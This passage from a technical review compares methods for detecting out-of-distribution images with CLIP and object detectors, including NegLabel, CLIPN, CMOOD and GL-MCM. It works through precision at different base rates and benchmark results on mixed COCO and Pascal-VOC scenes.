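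precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

TPR is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, here 95%. GL-MCM's FPR95 with ViT-B/16 is about 62% on COCO and 31% on Pascal-VOC. If 5% of scraped images are ID, these rates give

0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.589) ≈ 7% and 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.2945) ≈ 14%.

Other base rates give very different results with the same detector:

| Share of ID images in the pool | Precision at 62% FPR | Precision at 31% FPR |
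|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 75.4% |

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect outside vision. Their detector looked for economic announcements by finding sharp moves in share-index futures, and they checked its detections against official calendars. They ran it on three pools of dates, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates had a real announcement. In these pools, 0%, 9.0% and 81.7% of the detections were false. Averaging the precision on the first two pools would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the third. The formula predicted 17.7%, and the actual precision was 18.3%.

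The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 56.5% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with only 12.8% of the alerts from an ensemble of detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher. The paper advises practitioners to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

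A team building a dataset can tolerate low precision if people check the accepted images. Out of 100,000 photographs with 5,000 ID images, GL-MCM would accept 63,650 at an FPR of 62% and 34,200 at 31%. Both sets would include 4,750 of the 5,000 ID images, and people would have about 36% or 66% fewer images to check. Without checking, both sets would be useless for most training. At this base rate, the FPR would have to fall to 5% for half of the accepted images to be ID, and to about 0.6% for 90% to be ID.

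Huang and colleagues warn that users of a dataset built by a detector usually can't identify its false items. This is easier with photographs, because a person can estimate the precision by looking at 100 accepted ones. It is harder to count the ID images that the detector wrongly rejects. At an FPR of 62%, the 36,350 rejected photographs would include 250 ID images, so a random sample of 300 would contain about two.

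A safety guard usually sees mostly ID inputs, so high precision can hide a poor detector. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 62%, the guard accepts 9,405 ID inputs and 62 of the 100 OOD inputs it was supposed to stop. More than 99% of the inputs it accepts are still ID. It also raises 533 alerts, of which only 38 are correct. At an FPR of 31%, it would still miss 31 OOD inputs, and about one alert in eight would be correct.

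## Does comparing the image with more labels help?

MCM scores a photograph by its best match with a known class, and GL-MCM adds the best match between a single patch and a known class. Other methods use more labels. Some add up the evidence for every known class, and others compare the photograph with names of unknown things or descriptions of known classes.

### Adding up the known classes

JointEnergy, the score from Wang and colleagues that rewards images with several known labels, adds up log(1 + exp(zᵢ)) over all labels, where zᵢ is the classifier's output for label i. They illustrate it with two images. One is a Pascal-VOC photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person, and the other shows an unknown class that the classifier took for a bird. The largest output is 1.63 for the first image and 2.14 for the second, so it ranks them the wrong way round. JointEnergy gives 3.23 and 2.19,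 because several moderate labels add up to more than one strong label. (The 2.14 is probably a log(1 + exp(z)) value already, since a raw output of 2.14 would contribute 2.25 by itself.)

With MS-COCO as ID and pictures of 20 other classes as OOD, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants, JointEnergy had an FPR95 of 33.48%, compared with 43.53% for using only the largest output. Adding up the raw outputs gave 95.46%, no better than guessing. For example, if a classifier with 80 labels gives 3 for a dog and −3 for every absent class, the raw outputs for a photograph of a dog add up to −234. An unknown image with −2.9 for every class gets −232, so it scores higher than the dog. JointEnergy turns negative outputs into values near zero before adding them up, which gives the dog 6.9 and the unknown image 4.3.

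JointEnergy needs a classifier trained on labelled ID images, so it isn't a zero-shot method. It also works badly with CLIP. Liu and colleagues, who developed CMOOD, tested JointEnergy and an older energy score on each model and reported the better result. With VOC as the ID dataset, a trained classifier had an FPR95 of 31.96% and 10.87% on two OOD collections, while CLIP had 81.93% and 90.18%. This is probably because CLIP's similarities to present and absent classes are all small positive numbers, so absent classes add almost as much to the sum as present ones.

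Later trained methods show that adding up labels doesn't always help. *YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues) adapts an object detector that divides the image into grids at three resolutions. The detector estimates whether each cell contains any object of interest and which classes are present. *YolOOD* multiplies the two estimates and takes the highest product for each class in each grid. It then adds the three results for each class and uses the highest total. With COCO as ID, average FPR95 rose from 7.97% to 39.50% when the totals of all classes were added instead.

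Zolfi and colleagues also consider the usual OOD collections too simple, because each picture has only one class. They built an OOD set of 11,669 photographs, each with several objects, none of them from the ID classes. With COCO as ID, their method had an FPR95 of 11.53% on this set, compared with 14.80% for JointEnergy and 16.39% for the largest output. JointEnergy beat the largest output by only 1.6 points here, down from ten points in the original test.

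Adding up label scores can also go wrong when an unknown object resembles several known ones. *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning* (Aguilar, 2025) shows ImageNet pictures that activate several COCO labels, perhaps because the animals look alike or the backgrounds are similar. Aguilar's method estimates the evidence for and against each label separately. In one OOD picture, it found evidence both for and against the same four labels. In ID pictures, the evidence against a label tends towards zero when the evidence for it is strong.

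### Names for unknown things

A zero-shot user has no trained classifier but can give CLIP any number of words. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, which adds 10,000 "negative labels" to the ID names. These are nouns and adjectives from WordNet that are far from the ID names.

NegLabel chooses these labels by computing the similarity between each candidate word and every ID name. It ignores the 5% of ID names closest to the candidate, so that a few unusual names don't determine the choice, and ranks the candidate by its similarity to the next closest name. It keeps the 10,000 candidates with the lowest similarity.

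If s₁ to s_K are the photograph's similarities to the ID names and n₁ to n_M those to the negative labels, the score is

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) / [Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ / τ)], with τ = 0.01.

This is the total softmax share of the ID names, the same score that Fort and colleagues used with the true names of the OOD classes. Jiang and colleagues also divide the negative labels into 100 groups, compute a score with each group and average the scores. An accidental match with one negative label then affects only one group's score.

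NegLabel's numerator includes all the ID names, so a cat and a dog in one photograph both count as evidence for ID. MCM does badly on such images because the softmax is split between the known classes. Jiang and colleagues show an example from ImageNet, a husky in a shark costume, which CLIP classifies as a great white shark. On average, however, the sum makes little difference. Without grouping, FPR95 was 28.19% with the sum and 27.48% with only the best ID name in the numerator. Most of the improvement over MCM must therefore come from the negative labels.

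That improvement is large on the standard ImageNet test. NegLabel's average FPR95 is 25.40%, compared with 43.93% for MCM in the same paper and 35.25% for GL-MCM at half weight. On the iNaturalist plants, which are almost free of contamination, NegLabel's FPR95 is 1.91%. ImageNet has few plant classes, which leaves many plant names available as negative labels.

The result depends heavily on the words, as Jiang and colleagues' own variations show:

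| Negative labels and prompt | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 selected words, "The nice {label}." | 25.40% |
| The same number of words, "A photo of a {label}." | 36.78% |
| 10,000 random WordNet words | 34.69% |
| Only the 100 words furthest from the ID names | 99.24% |
| 50,000 selected words | 31.67% |
| 10,000 words selected from Wikipedia titles | 47.78% |

The 100 most distant words are useless because hardly any photograph, ID or OOD, matches them. With too many words, some start to match ID photographs. Jiang and colleagues compared these settings on the same four OOD collections used for the 25.40% figure, so the gain may be smaller with a different list of classes.

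Negative labels can also cause a detector to reject ordinary ID photographs. *NegRefine* found that NegLabel's selection can include subcategories of known classes, such as "blue-eyed African daisy" when "daisy" is an ID class. CLIP tends to give specific names a higher similarity than general ones, so a photograph of a daisy may match the negative label better than "daisy". NegLabel can select such a label partly because its rule ignores the 50 closest ID names when there are 1,000. A label that is close to "daisy" but far from nearly all the other names can therefore count as distant.

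Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, warn that using a large raw list of outside words makes a detector reject most ID images. The many extra words take softmax probability away from the ID names, and some are near-synonyms of them. This warning and Jiang and colleagues' good results with random words could both hold if extra words lower the scores of ID and OOD images alike. A fixed threshold would then reject too many ID images, even though the order of the scores, and so FPR95, would still be good. Ding and Pang group the outside words into clusters, average the vectors in each cluster, and discard the averages that are too close to an ID name.

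Newer methods use language models to generate the extra names. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses text prompts and images to generate possible OOD classes with a multimodal model, then adds them to the ID names. *NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detection. It generates candidates with a language model and keeps those with the lowest similarity to any one ID name. Taken literally, this rule could keep a synonym of "dog" when "dog" and "aeroplane" are both ID names, because the synonym is very different from "aeroplane".

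### How a negative label can reject a mixed image

Suppose that "stretcher" is the only ID name, "nurse" is a negative label, and all other words match too weakly to matter. A photograph has a similarity of 0.26 to "stretcher" and 0.18 to "nurse". Its NegLabel score is

exp(26) / [exp(26) + exp(18)] ≈ 99.97%.

Now suppose that a nurse is standing next to the stretcher, which raises the similarity to "nurse" to 0.28 but leaves the similarity to "stretcher" unchanged. The score becomes

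exp(26) / [exp(26) + exp(28)] ≈ 12%.

The stretcher matches its name as well as before, but the nurse increases the denominator. MCM's score would be the same for both photographs because its formula doesn't include the label "nurse".

Grouping reduces this effect when only one negative label matches. If "nurse" is in one of the 100 groups, the average score is still about 99%. But WordNet has many words for people, and several may match the same nurse. If such words appear in 60 groups and each has a similarity of 0.28, the average falls to about 47%.

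This harms a user who follows the any-ID rule and wants every stretcher. It could help a user who follows the all-ID rule, because the score now responds to something unknown in the picture, which no choice of λ in GL-MCM can achieve. But it responds only to unknown objects that are prominent and match a negative label. In the earlier example of a large dog with a small mug, adding "mug" as a negative label gives a score of 99.998%. The blurred dog without a mug scores lower, at 99.97%, so no threshold can accept the blurred dog and reject the photograph with the mug. NegLabel compares the known and unknown names that best match the image, so it is closer to the dominant-object rule than to the all-ID rule.

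This behaviour can improve results on the standard ImageNet test because some Places photographs contain ID objects. If a negative label matches the scene around such an object, NegLabel rejects the photograph and gets a lower (better) FPR95. Its FPR95 on Places is 35.59%, well below the 56.5% of a perfect any-ID detector.

Another test by Jiang and colleagues gives some evidence in NegLabel's favour. The ID images show birds against land or water, and the OOD images show similar backgrounds without birds. FPR95 was 9.50% for NegLabel and 14.45% for MCM, so the negative labels did not make the detector reject birds because of their surroundings. However, the test doesn't include images with a person in front of the known object, and a person may be harder to disregard than a background.

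### A text encoder for "no"

A detector can also use negative text without naming any unknown object, by checking whether each known class is absent. Ordinary CLIP is bad at this. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it to compare pictures of dogs with texts saying that a dog or a cat was or was not present. The similarity scores overlapped so much that they were of little use.

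Their method, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder for negative texts such as "a photo without a dog". Wang, Li and colleagues started with a copy of CLIP's text encoder and left the image encoder unchanged. Using CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, they trained the copy to match each image with the negated captions of other images, but not with the negated version of the image's own caption. CLIPN still counts as zero-shot because this training doesn't use images of the user's classes. Miyai and colleagues note in their survey that the training takes a lot of computation, but that the trained model then works across many domains.

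Let p_k be the ordinary softmax probability of class k, and let q_k be the probability that the image matches the negative text for class k better than the positive one. The better of CLIPN's two scores is

S(x) = p₁(1 − q₁) + … + p_K(1 − q_K).

On the standard ImageNet test, CLIPN had an average FPR95 of 31.10%, compared with 42.74% for MCM. Part of this gain may come from the underlying model. Wang, Li and colleagues used OpenCLIP but took MCM's result from Ming and colleagues, who used OpenAI's CLIP. Using the largest raw similarity as the score gave an FPR95 of 52.49% with OpenCLIP, compared with 69.08% in Ming and colleagues' test. NegLabel has a lower average FPR95 than CLIPN because it does much better on the plants and better on SUN, although CLIPN is slightly ahead on Places and Textures.

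In principle, CLIPN suits the any-ID rule better than NegLabel does. CLIPN compares the image with text such as "a photo without a stretcher", which is still false when a nurse stands beside the stretcher, and it doesn't use a label for "nurse". But CLIPN uses the same global feature as MCM, so it may still miss a small stretcher.

CLIPN also offers a decision rule that needs no threshold, which would spare zero-shot users from having to choose one. The rule treats 1 − S(x) as the probability of an unknown class and rejects the image if this is higher than every p_k. It can fail when an image contains several known objects. Suppose there are four, each with p_k = 25% and q_k = 30%. The probability of an unknown class is then 30%, so the rule rejects the image. If only one known object were present, with p_k = 100% and the same q_k, the rule would accept the image. S(x) is 70% in both cases,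 so a detector with an ordinary threshold would treat the two images alike.

### Concepts around each class

CMOOD is designed for images with several labels and needs no training. For each ID class, Liu and colleagues ask GPT-4 for typical features, broader categories and things that often appear with the class. After filtering, these become the "positive concepts", such as "four-legged creature" for "dog". The "negative concepts" come from WordNet and are selected much as in NegLabel.

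CMOOD compares the photograph's global feature with all the ID names B, the positive concepts P and the negative concepts N. For each set, it takes the average of the k highest similarities, written μ_k. The score has two parts:

S(x) = [μ_k(B) − μ_k(P)] + [μ_k(B) − μ_k(N)].

The second part rejects images that match something distant from the ID classes. The first is meant for look-alikes. An okapi shares many features with a giraffe, so it may match the description of a giraffe better than the name. A real giraffe should match the name better. The following invented similarities, with k = 1, show how the two parts work when "giraffe" is an ID class:

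| Photograph | Best ID name | Best positive concept | Best negative concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 |
| Okapi | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Giraffe behind a large tent | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.03 + 0.00 = 0.03 |

The tent lowers the giraffe's score to that of the okapi. CMOOD therefore has the same weakness as NegLabel on mixed images, although its penalty grows in proportion to the similarity instead of exponentially. The positive concepts may add to the problem, since they include things that often appear with a class. If GPT-4 lists "leash" for "dog", a leash in the photograph can lower the dog's score.

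Averaging over several matches gives higher scores to photographs with several known objects. With k = 5, one name with a similarity of 0.30 and four at 0.18 average 0.204, while two names at 0.28 and three at 0.18 average 0.220. Averaging can also keep a mixed image from being rejected if its unknown object matches only one negative concept, because the other four matches are weak.

Liu and colleagues also tested each part of the score separately:

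| Parts used | VOC FPR95 | COCO FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive concepts only | 36.43 | 33.70 |
| Negative concepts only | 36.12 | 48.87 |
| Both | 24.78 | 29.08 |

Positive and negative concepts both help, and on COCO the positive ones help more. But the full score has an FPR95 of 20.37% and 21.63% in the two COCO tests of the main comparison, and 29.08% in this experiment. The two experiments must have used different settings, and the gap between their results is larger than the gain from adding negative concepts on COCO.

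### How CMOOD compares with the other methods

Liu and colleagues compared the zero-shot methods on VOC and COCO, using a Vision Transformer version of CLIP. The table gives FPR95 for each pair of ID and OOD images, followed by the average AUROC over the four pairs, in per cent:

| Method | VOC, ImageNet-22K as OOD | VOC, Textures as OOD | COCO, ImageNet-22K as OOD | COCO, Textures as OOD | Average AUROC |
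|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 73.81 | 53.67 | 63.34 | 49.22 | 86.0 |
| GL-MCM | 72.98 | 64.74 | 48.96 | 45.06 | 86.7 |
| NegLabel | 35.83 | 43.14 | 33.24 | 47.33 | 89.0 |
| CLIPN | 64.78 | 37.42 | 44.63 | 25.37 | 89.6 |
| CMOOD | 23.87 | 21.58 | 20.37 | 21.63 | 94.8 |

CMOOD has the best result of these five methods in every column. NegLabel is second on ImageNet-22K and CLIPN is second on Textures, so neither way of using negative text is always better. With a ResNet version of CLIP, CMOOD's FPR95 on Textures falls to 8.76% for VOC and 10.53% for COCO. The ResNet also did better on patterns in the tests of L-MCM, which suggests that the choice of encoder affects results on Textures whichever scoring method is used.

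GL-MCM's results vary much more. Compared with MCM, it lowers FPR95 by 14.4 points when COCO is ID and ImageNet-22K is OOD, but by only 0.8 points when VOC is ID. On VOC with Textures, it is 11 points worse than MCM. This result may be an error, because the table gives the same 64.74% for an older score based on the top softmax probability. Miyai and colleagues found that GL-MCM did better than MCM on Textures when they used their own VOC images.

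These numbers can't be compared with GL-MCM's own results, because the ID images differ. Liu and colleagues describe theirs only as Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, and don't mention the curated sets in which every photograph mixes known and unknown objects. If they used all 80 COCO classes as ID, "person" is a known class, so a photograph of a dog with its owner shows two known objects, whereas in the curated set the owner is unknown. CMOOD's lead may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles mixed images.

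The results are weaker on harder unknown classes. With ImageNet as ID and NINCO as OOD, FPR95 was 69.91% for CMOOD, 72.81% for NegLabel and 83.39% for MCM. With COCO as ID, CMOOD's FPR95 on NINCO was 40.58%, but some of NINCO's images may not be OOD in this case. NINCO excludes photographs that show ImageNet objects, but ImageNet has no general "person" class, so a photograph of an unfamiliar dish with someone behind it could count as OOD even though "person" is a COCO class.

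Researchers could directly test whether negative labels harm detection in mixed images by running NegLabel and CMOOD twice on the 5,000 curated COCO photographs, once with the names of the 20 OOD classes among the negative labels and once without any words for those classes. If the detectors accepted fewer photographs in the first run at the same false positive rate, naming the unknown objects would be the cause.

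## Do better region features, object detectors or multimodal chat models solve the problem?

Extra labels change what a detector compares the image with, but not the image features. If CLIP's patch vectors barely encode a stretcher in the corner of a photograph, no list of labels will help the detector find it. Other researchers have instead tried to improve the features, or have replaced CLIP with models built to find objects.

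### Regions from a segmentation model

GL-MCM can use any region vectors that match CLIP's text vectors. Miyai and colleagues tried those of SAN (Side Adapter Network), a small network attached to CLIP that divides a photograph into areas and names them from any list of classes. A SAN vector can describe a whole dog, while a patch vector belongs to one small square. They put these vectors into the L-MCM formula in place of CLIP's patches. The results are in per cent:

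| Score | VOC FPR95 | VOC AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MCM, CLIP patches | 48.72 | 88.08 | 73.59 | 73.73 |
| L-MCM, SAN regions | 16.40 | 96.31 | 48.29 | 85.96 |
| GL-MCM, CLIP patches | 31.12 | 93.81 | 35.25 | 91.51 |
| GL-MCM, SAN regions | 16.26 | 96.42 | 32.91 | 92.10 |
| CLIPN | 21.82 | 95.97 | 31.10 | 93.10 |

On the mixed VOC photographs, SAN cuts GL-MCM's FPR95 almost in half. The global score then helps by only 0.14 points, which fits the idea that L-MCM struggles with large objects because it processes them in fragments. On ImageNet, the global score still lowers FPR95 by 15 points, and CLIPN performs slightly better.

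CLIPN beats ordinary GL-MCM by nine points on the mixed VOC photographs, even though it uses only the global feature. A method can therefore recover a known object that appears beside unknown ones without using patches. CLIPN's negative texts may extract more information from the global feature than the class names alone do.

The temperature matters with SAN too. At τ = 0.01, the usual setting for segmentation, FPR95 was 21.48% on VOC and 69.81% on ImageNet.

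SAN's success on VOC may not carry over to rare classes. Its developers trained it on COCO photographs with a class label for every pixel, and COCO's classes include all 20 of Pascal-VOC's. The user supplies only class names, but the training data already included thousands of outlined dogs and people, and no outlined stretchers. The gain on ImageNet, where most classes have no such outlines, is only 2.3 points.

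### Simplifying CLIP's weights

Li and colleagues, whose reruns of GL-MCM closely matched the original results, developed SeTAR to change CLIP itself. The method rests on the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices in order of importance:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Dropping the last terms gives a low-rank approximation. Li and colleagues expect this to remove noise while keeping what the model needs.

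SeTAR changes one matrix in each of the 24 layers of CLIP's two encoders. It goes through the layers one at a time, tries removing 5% to 40% of the terms in steps of 5%, and keeps whichever option gives the lowest loss, including leaving the layer unchanged. This takes 192 trials, while testing every combination would take 9²⁴.

SeTAR trains no weights, but its search computes the loss on ID images, so a user who has only class names can't run it. For the VOC test, Li and colleagues used the 94 photographs they had set aside.

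With the GL-MCM score, SeTAR lowered average FPR95 from 35.29% to 33.12% on ImageNet and from 29.44% to 23.86% on VOC. Almost two thirds of the VOC gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 41.61% to 20.35%. When the OOD images were COCO photographs, which look most like the ID photographs, FPR95 fell only from 43.70% to 40.70%. SeTAR therefore seems to help mainly by preventing false matches with patterns, and much less by finding known objects in crowded scenes.

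### Parts of objects instead of patches

The component-based method of Liu and colleagues, called CoOD, is a response to their objection that adding a global score to a local one is only a compromise. A patch is an arbitrary square, whereas a part such as a handle has a name that CLIP can match. CoOD works as follows:

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each ID class.
2. A heat map of what CLIP responds to locates the object and then each part.
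3. CoOD blurs everything outside a part and computes a vector for what remains.
4. The Component Shift Score multiplies the probability of the class, taken from the whole image, by the average probability of its parts. CoOD keeps the highest result over all classes.
5. The Compositional Consistency Score matches patches from the parts to those in stored ID images. It is high if the features agree and the parts have a similar layout.
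6. CoOD adds the two scores, with a weight α on the second.

The first score should identify a bucket as unknown when only "basket" is known, because the bucket's body has the wrong texture. The second score is meant for cases like the cup with basket-like parts. It requires storing 1% of the training images, or about 12,800 for ImageNet, so the full method is not zero-shot.

Liu and colleagues also tested CoOD-F, a faster version that compares the names of the parts with CLIP's global feature. It skips the location step and needs no ID images. In the bird test, half of the species in each group were ID and most of the OOD birds were their close relatives:

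| Method | ImageNet FPR95 | Birds FPR95 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 37.6 | 73.0 | 89 |
| GL-MCM | 35.7 | 76.3 | Not reported |
| CoOD-F | 17.9 | 31.7 | 85 |
| CoOD | 18.6 | 22.7 | 1.5 |

On ImageNet, CoOD-F does slightly better than the full method, CoOD, without using regions, so most of the improvement there must come from the names of the parts. On birds, the regions and stored images add another nine points. At the speeds in the table, 100,000 photographs would take CoOD-F about 20 minutes and CoOD more than 18 hours.

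The full CoOD method has a clearer advantage when the parts of an object are strangely arranged. Liu and colleagues generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, and CoOD's FPR95 on them was 46.4%, compared with 95.5% for MCM and 94.5% for GL-MCM. But this test concerns the layout of one object, not a scene with several.

None of these tests isolates mixed images, and CoOD's design could make it perform poorly on them. The class probability still comes from the whole photograph, so people around a stretcher can lower it just as they lower the MCM score. If the people also hide two of the stretcher's four parts, half of the terms in the average have no visible evidence. Blurring the surroundings may help with the parts that remain visible, but CoOD-F doesn't do this.

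### Training on a few labelled images

A user can adapt CLIP's prompts by labelling a few images per class, but this is no longer zero-shot. CoOp, the basic method, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors and trains only these vectors on the labelled images. LoCoOp, an earlier method by Miyai and colleagues, also learns from the background. It ranks the ID names by their similarity to each patch and treats the patch as OOD if the image's label isn't near the top. Training then makes such patches match all ID names about equally.

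With 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet, Miyai and colleagues report these averages:

| Training | FPR95 with the MCM score | FPR95 with the GL-MCM score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.74 | 35.25 |
| CoOp | 36.83 | 30.03 |
| LoCoOp | 33.98 | 28.68 |

The fall from 33.98% to 28.68% comes from changing the score, not from LoCoOp's training. With the GL-MCM score, learning from background patches improves on CoOp by only 1.4 points. LoCoOp gains 6.6 points over no training, and well over half of that gain comes from Textures. On the iNaturalist plants, it gains less than one point.

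Whether training on one image per class helps depends on the method. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), LoCoOp trained on one image per class had an FPR95 of 35.45%, almost the same as the 35.47% for GL-MCM without training. CoOp did worse, at 39.07%, while FA, a newer way of training prompts, reached 29.91%.

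The same paper introduces FoBoR, which refines how LoCoOp treats patches. It puts more weight on background patches that attend strongly to CLIP's class token, because these are more likely to influence the prediction. It also makes training rely less on foreground patches that resemble another class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears. At 16 images per class, FoBoR lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 30.60% to 28.16%. The background change alone gave 28.07%, so there is little evidence that adding the foreground change helps. These are averages of three runs, which varied by up to about 1.6 points.

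LoCoOp's rule for background patches can fail when a photograph shows several known objects. In the picture labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a window shade, "computer mouse" may not rank high among the predicted classes for the shade's patches. Training would then teach the detector to treat window shades as unknown, although "window shade" is on the list of known classes. Volkov and colleagues found more than one ImageNet class in a third of the validation photographs, so this error could be common.

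In *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching*, Chen, Fang and Xue (2026) treat the 50 patches that best match the label as positive examples and the next 50 as difficult negatives. They use the negatives to train 300 extra prompts that represent unknown things. With 16 images per class, FPR95 on ImageNet was 21.37%, compared with 28.66% for LoCoOp.

Their score, S-MCM, accounts for much of this gain. With the same trained prompts, FPR95 was 32.9% with the GL-MCM score and 21.4% with S-MCM. L-MCM applies softmax to the class names at each patch, and S-MCM adds a softmax over the patches for each class name:

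exp(s_ik / τ) / [exp(s_1k / τ) + … + exp(s_Nk / τ)],

where s_ik is the similarity of patch i to class k and N is the number of patches. This value is high when a patch matches a name better than the rest of the picture does. That should suit a small known object among unknown ones. Suppose ten of 196 patches have a similarity of 0.30 to "stretcher" and the others 0.18. At τ = 1, each stretcher patch gets 0.0057. If the stretcher filled the picture and every patch had 0.30, each would get 1/196, or 0.0051.

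S-MCM loses part of this advantage because it averages the 50 highest values. A stretcher that covers ten patches can supply only ten high values for its own name. Chen and colleagues found that 50 worked best with ImageNet classes, whose photographs usually show large objects. A smaller number might work better for crowded scenes.

They also split ImageNet in half. With the first 500 classes as ID, mostly animals and other natural things, GL-MCM had an FPR95 of 13.84% without training. With the last 500, mostly man-made objects, it had 40.85%, and even the trained method had 26.30%, so the choice of classes can matter more than the choice of method. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher FPR95 on man-made objects to the greater similarity among their names. Contamination may also contribute, because scenes are more likely to contain a pole or a plate than a beagle. But it can't be the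 whole explanation, because FPR95 also rose from 4.30% to 20.49% on the nearly clean plant images.

All these few-shot results come from tests with ImageNet classes, so they don't show how much training would help on the mixed COCO or VOC photographs.

### Detectors that take class names

An open-vocabulary object detector draws boxes around objects that match a text, so it seems made for the any-ID rule. If it finds a stretcher, the system accepts the photograph. Miyai and colleagues compared GL-MCM with one such detector, Grounding DINO, on their mixed COCO photographs:

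| Method | AUROC | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 85.55% | 19 ms | 2.10 GB |
| GL-MCM | 87.94% | 32 ms | 2.14 GB |
| Grounding DINO | 87.21% | 87 ms | 4.09 GB |

The two better methods perform almost equally well, which is surprising because one of them, Grounding DINO, is designed to locate objects. Any unlabelled traffic lights or cups in the VOC photographs would lower its score, because the test counts finding them as an error.

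Grounding DINO would take about two and a half hours to process 100,000 photographs and GL-MCM just under an hour, so speed hardly matters for a one-off search. Grounding DINO's limit on class names is more serious. It takes all the names as one text of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Miyai and colleagues couldn't test it with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A user could split the list into 12 passes, assuming three tokens per name, which would take about one second per photograph. However, scores from separate passes might not be comparable.

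Newer models can avoid this limit on the length of the list, though longer lists take more time. *SAM3-O2D2* uses SAM 3, which takes each class name as a separate prompt. On an A100 graphics processor, SAM 3 needs 63 milliseconds to encode the image and another 36 to look for one class, so searching for stretchers alone would take about 0.1 seconds per photograph. Looking for three classes takes 53 milliseconds instead of 36. If the time kept growing at that rate, a list of 60 names would take about 0.6 seconds and a list of 1,000 almost nine.

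*SAM3-O2D2* doesn't use the model to search whole photographs for ID names, however. It uses SAM 3 to check the boxes of another detector.

### Marking the unknown object

In *SAM3-O2D2*, a detector trained on the ID classes draws boxes and gives each one a class. SAM 3 then looks for that class in the same place. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow and SAM 3 finds no cow there, the system marks the box as OOD.

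With Pascal-VOC classes as ID and COCO objects as OOD, the method had an FPR95 of 6.56% and an AUROC of 97.52%. FPR95 was 3.72% for large objects and 21.74% for small ones. The paper calls the method zero-shot because the check needs no training, but a user still needs a detector trained on labelled boxes for the ID classes.

The same comparison includes CLIP methods that treat each cropped box as an image. GL-MCM had an FPR95 of 78.56%, worse than MCM's 62.47%. This makes sense if a crop contains little besides one object, because there are few neighbours to separate it from, but each patch could still produce a false match. *RUNA* (2025) also discusses the limits of using image-level CLIP methods on single objects, and uses a few labelled examples to align region features with text.

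These numbers don't measure performance on mixed scenes, because known and unknown objects never share an image in the standard test. To allow partly for this, *SAM3-O2D2* requires SAM 3's box to overlap the detector's by at least 20% (the shared area divided by the combined area), although 10% gave slightly better results. If the elephant stood next to a real cow, a looser rule could let the cow's box confirm the wrong label.

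PLUM, a score by Lee and colleagues, doesn't require a second model. It measures how far the features inside a box lie from the average features of each ID class. It then compares this distance only with those of known objects whose boxes are similar in size and match the box in whether they touch the edge of the image. With a single comparison group for VOC, a threshold meant to reject 5% of known objects rejected between 0.05% and 20.1%, depending on the size and position of the box. With separate groups, the range was 0.8% to 7.5%, and average AUROC rose from 74.2% to 93.0%.

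This result is also relevant to GL-MCM, which uses one threshold for known objects of every size. A similar correction could stop it from rejecting too many small known objects, but the user would need to know the object's size, which class names don't provide.

Lee and colleagues also scored boxes that contained no object, to check whether PLUM responds to the object or to the collection the photograph comes from. The AUROC for these boxes should be 50%, and it was within six points of that in three of four tests. With VOC as ID and OpenImages as OOD, it was 73.5%, so part of PLUM's apparent success there does not come from detecting unknown objects.

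Both methods can assess only the boxes that a detector draws. Ilyas and colleagues address the objects it misses by teaching a detector an extra class, "OOD". To create training images, they use an image generator to add unlikely objects, such as penguins, to street scenes. Grounding DINO then checks that the object is there and corrects its box. The fine-tuned detector can mark known cars and an unknown obstacle in the same scene, a mixed case that the standard object-level test leaves out.

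On RoadObstacle, a set of real street scenes, a detector fine-tuned in this way found 474 of 557 unknown objects, or 85%, and drew 471 false boxes. An ordinary detector, trained only on the known classes, found 142 of the objects, even when a box with any class label counted as a success. On RoadAnomaly, whose pictures come from the web, the fine-tuned detector found 57% of the unknown objects with 1,222 false boxes, while the ordinary detector found 61% with 6,772. Accuracy on known objects fell slightly with fine-tuning, from 42.2 to 40.6 on a standard measure that runs to 100.

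This suits a car maker, who can train a detector on labelled street scenes, but not someone who is collecting pictures of stretchers and has only the word "stretcher" to work with.

### Asking a multimodal chat model

A multimodal chat model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Its main attraction is that the user can state the rule. The question "Is there a stretcher anywhere in this picture?" expresses the any-ID rule. The question "Does it show anything apart from dogs and their surroundings?" comes close to the all-ID rule, which no value of λ in GL-MCM can produce. A user could also specify that a dog printed on a mug doesn't count.

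How well this works on mixed images is unclear. In their paper on CMOOD, Liu and colleagues distinguish methods that prompt a model for a verdict from those that compare vectors, and they chose the second approach. There seems to be no published test of a chat model answering such questions about photographs like those in the mixed COCO set that compares its errors and cost with GL-MCM's.

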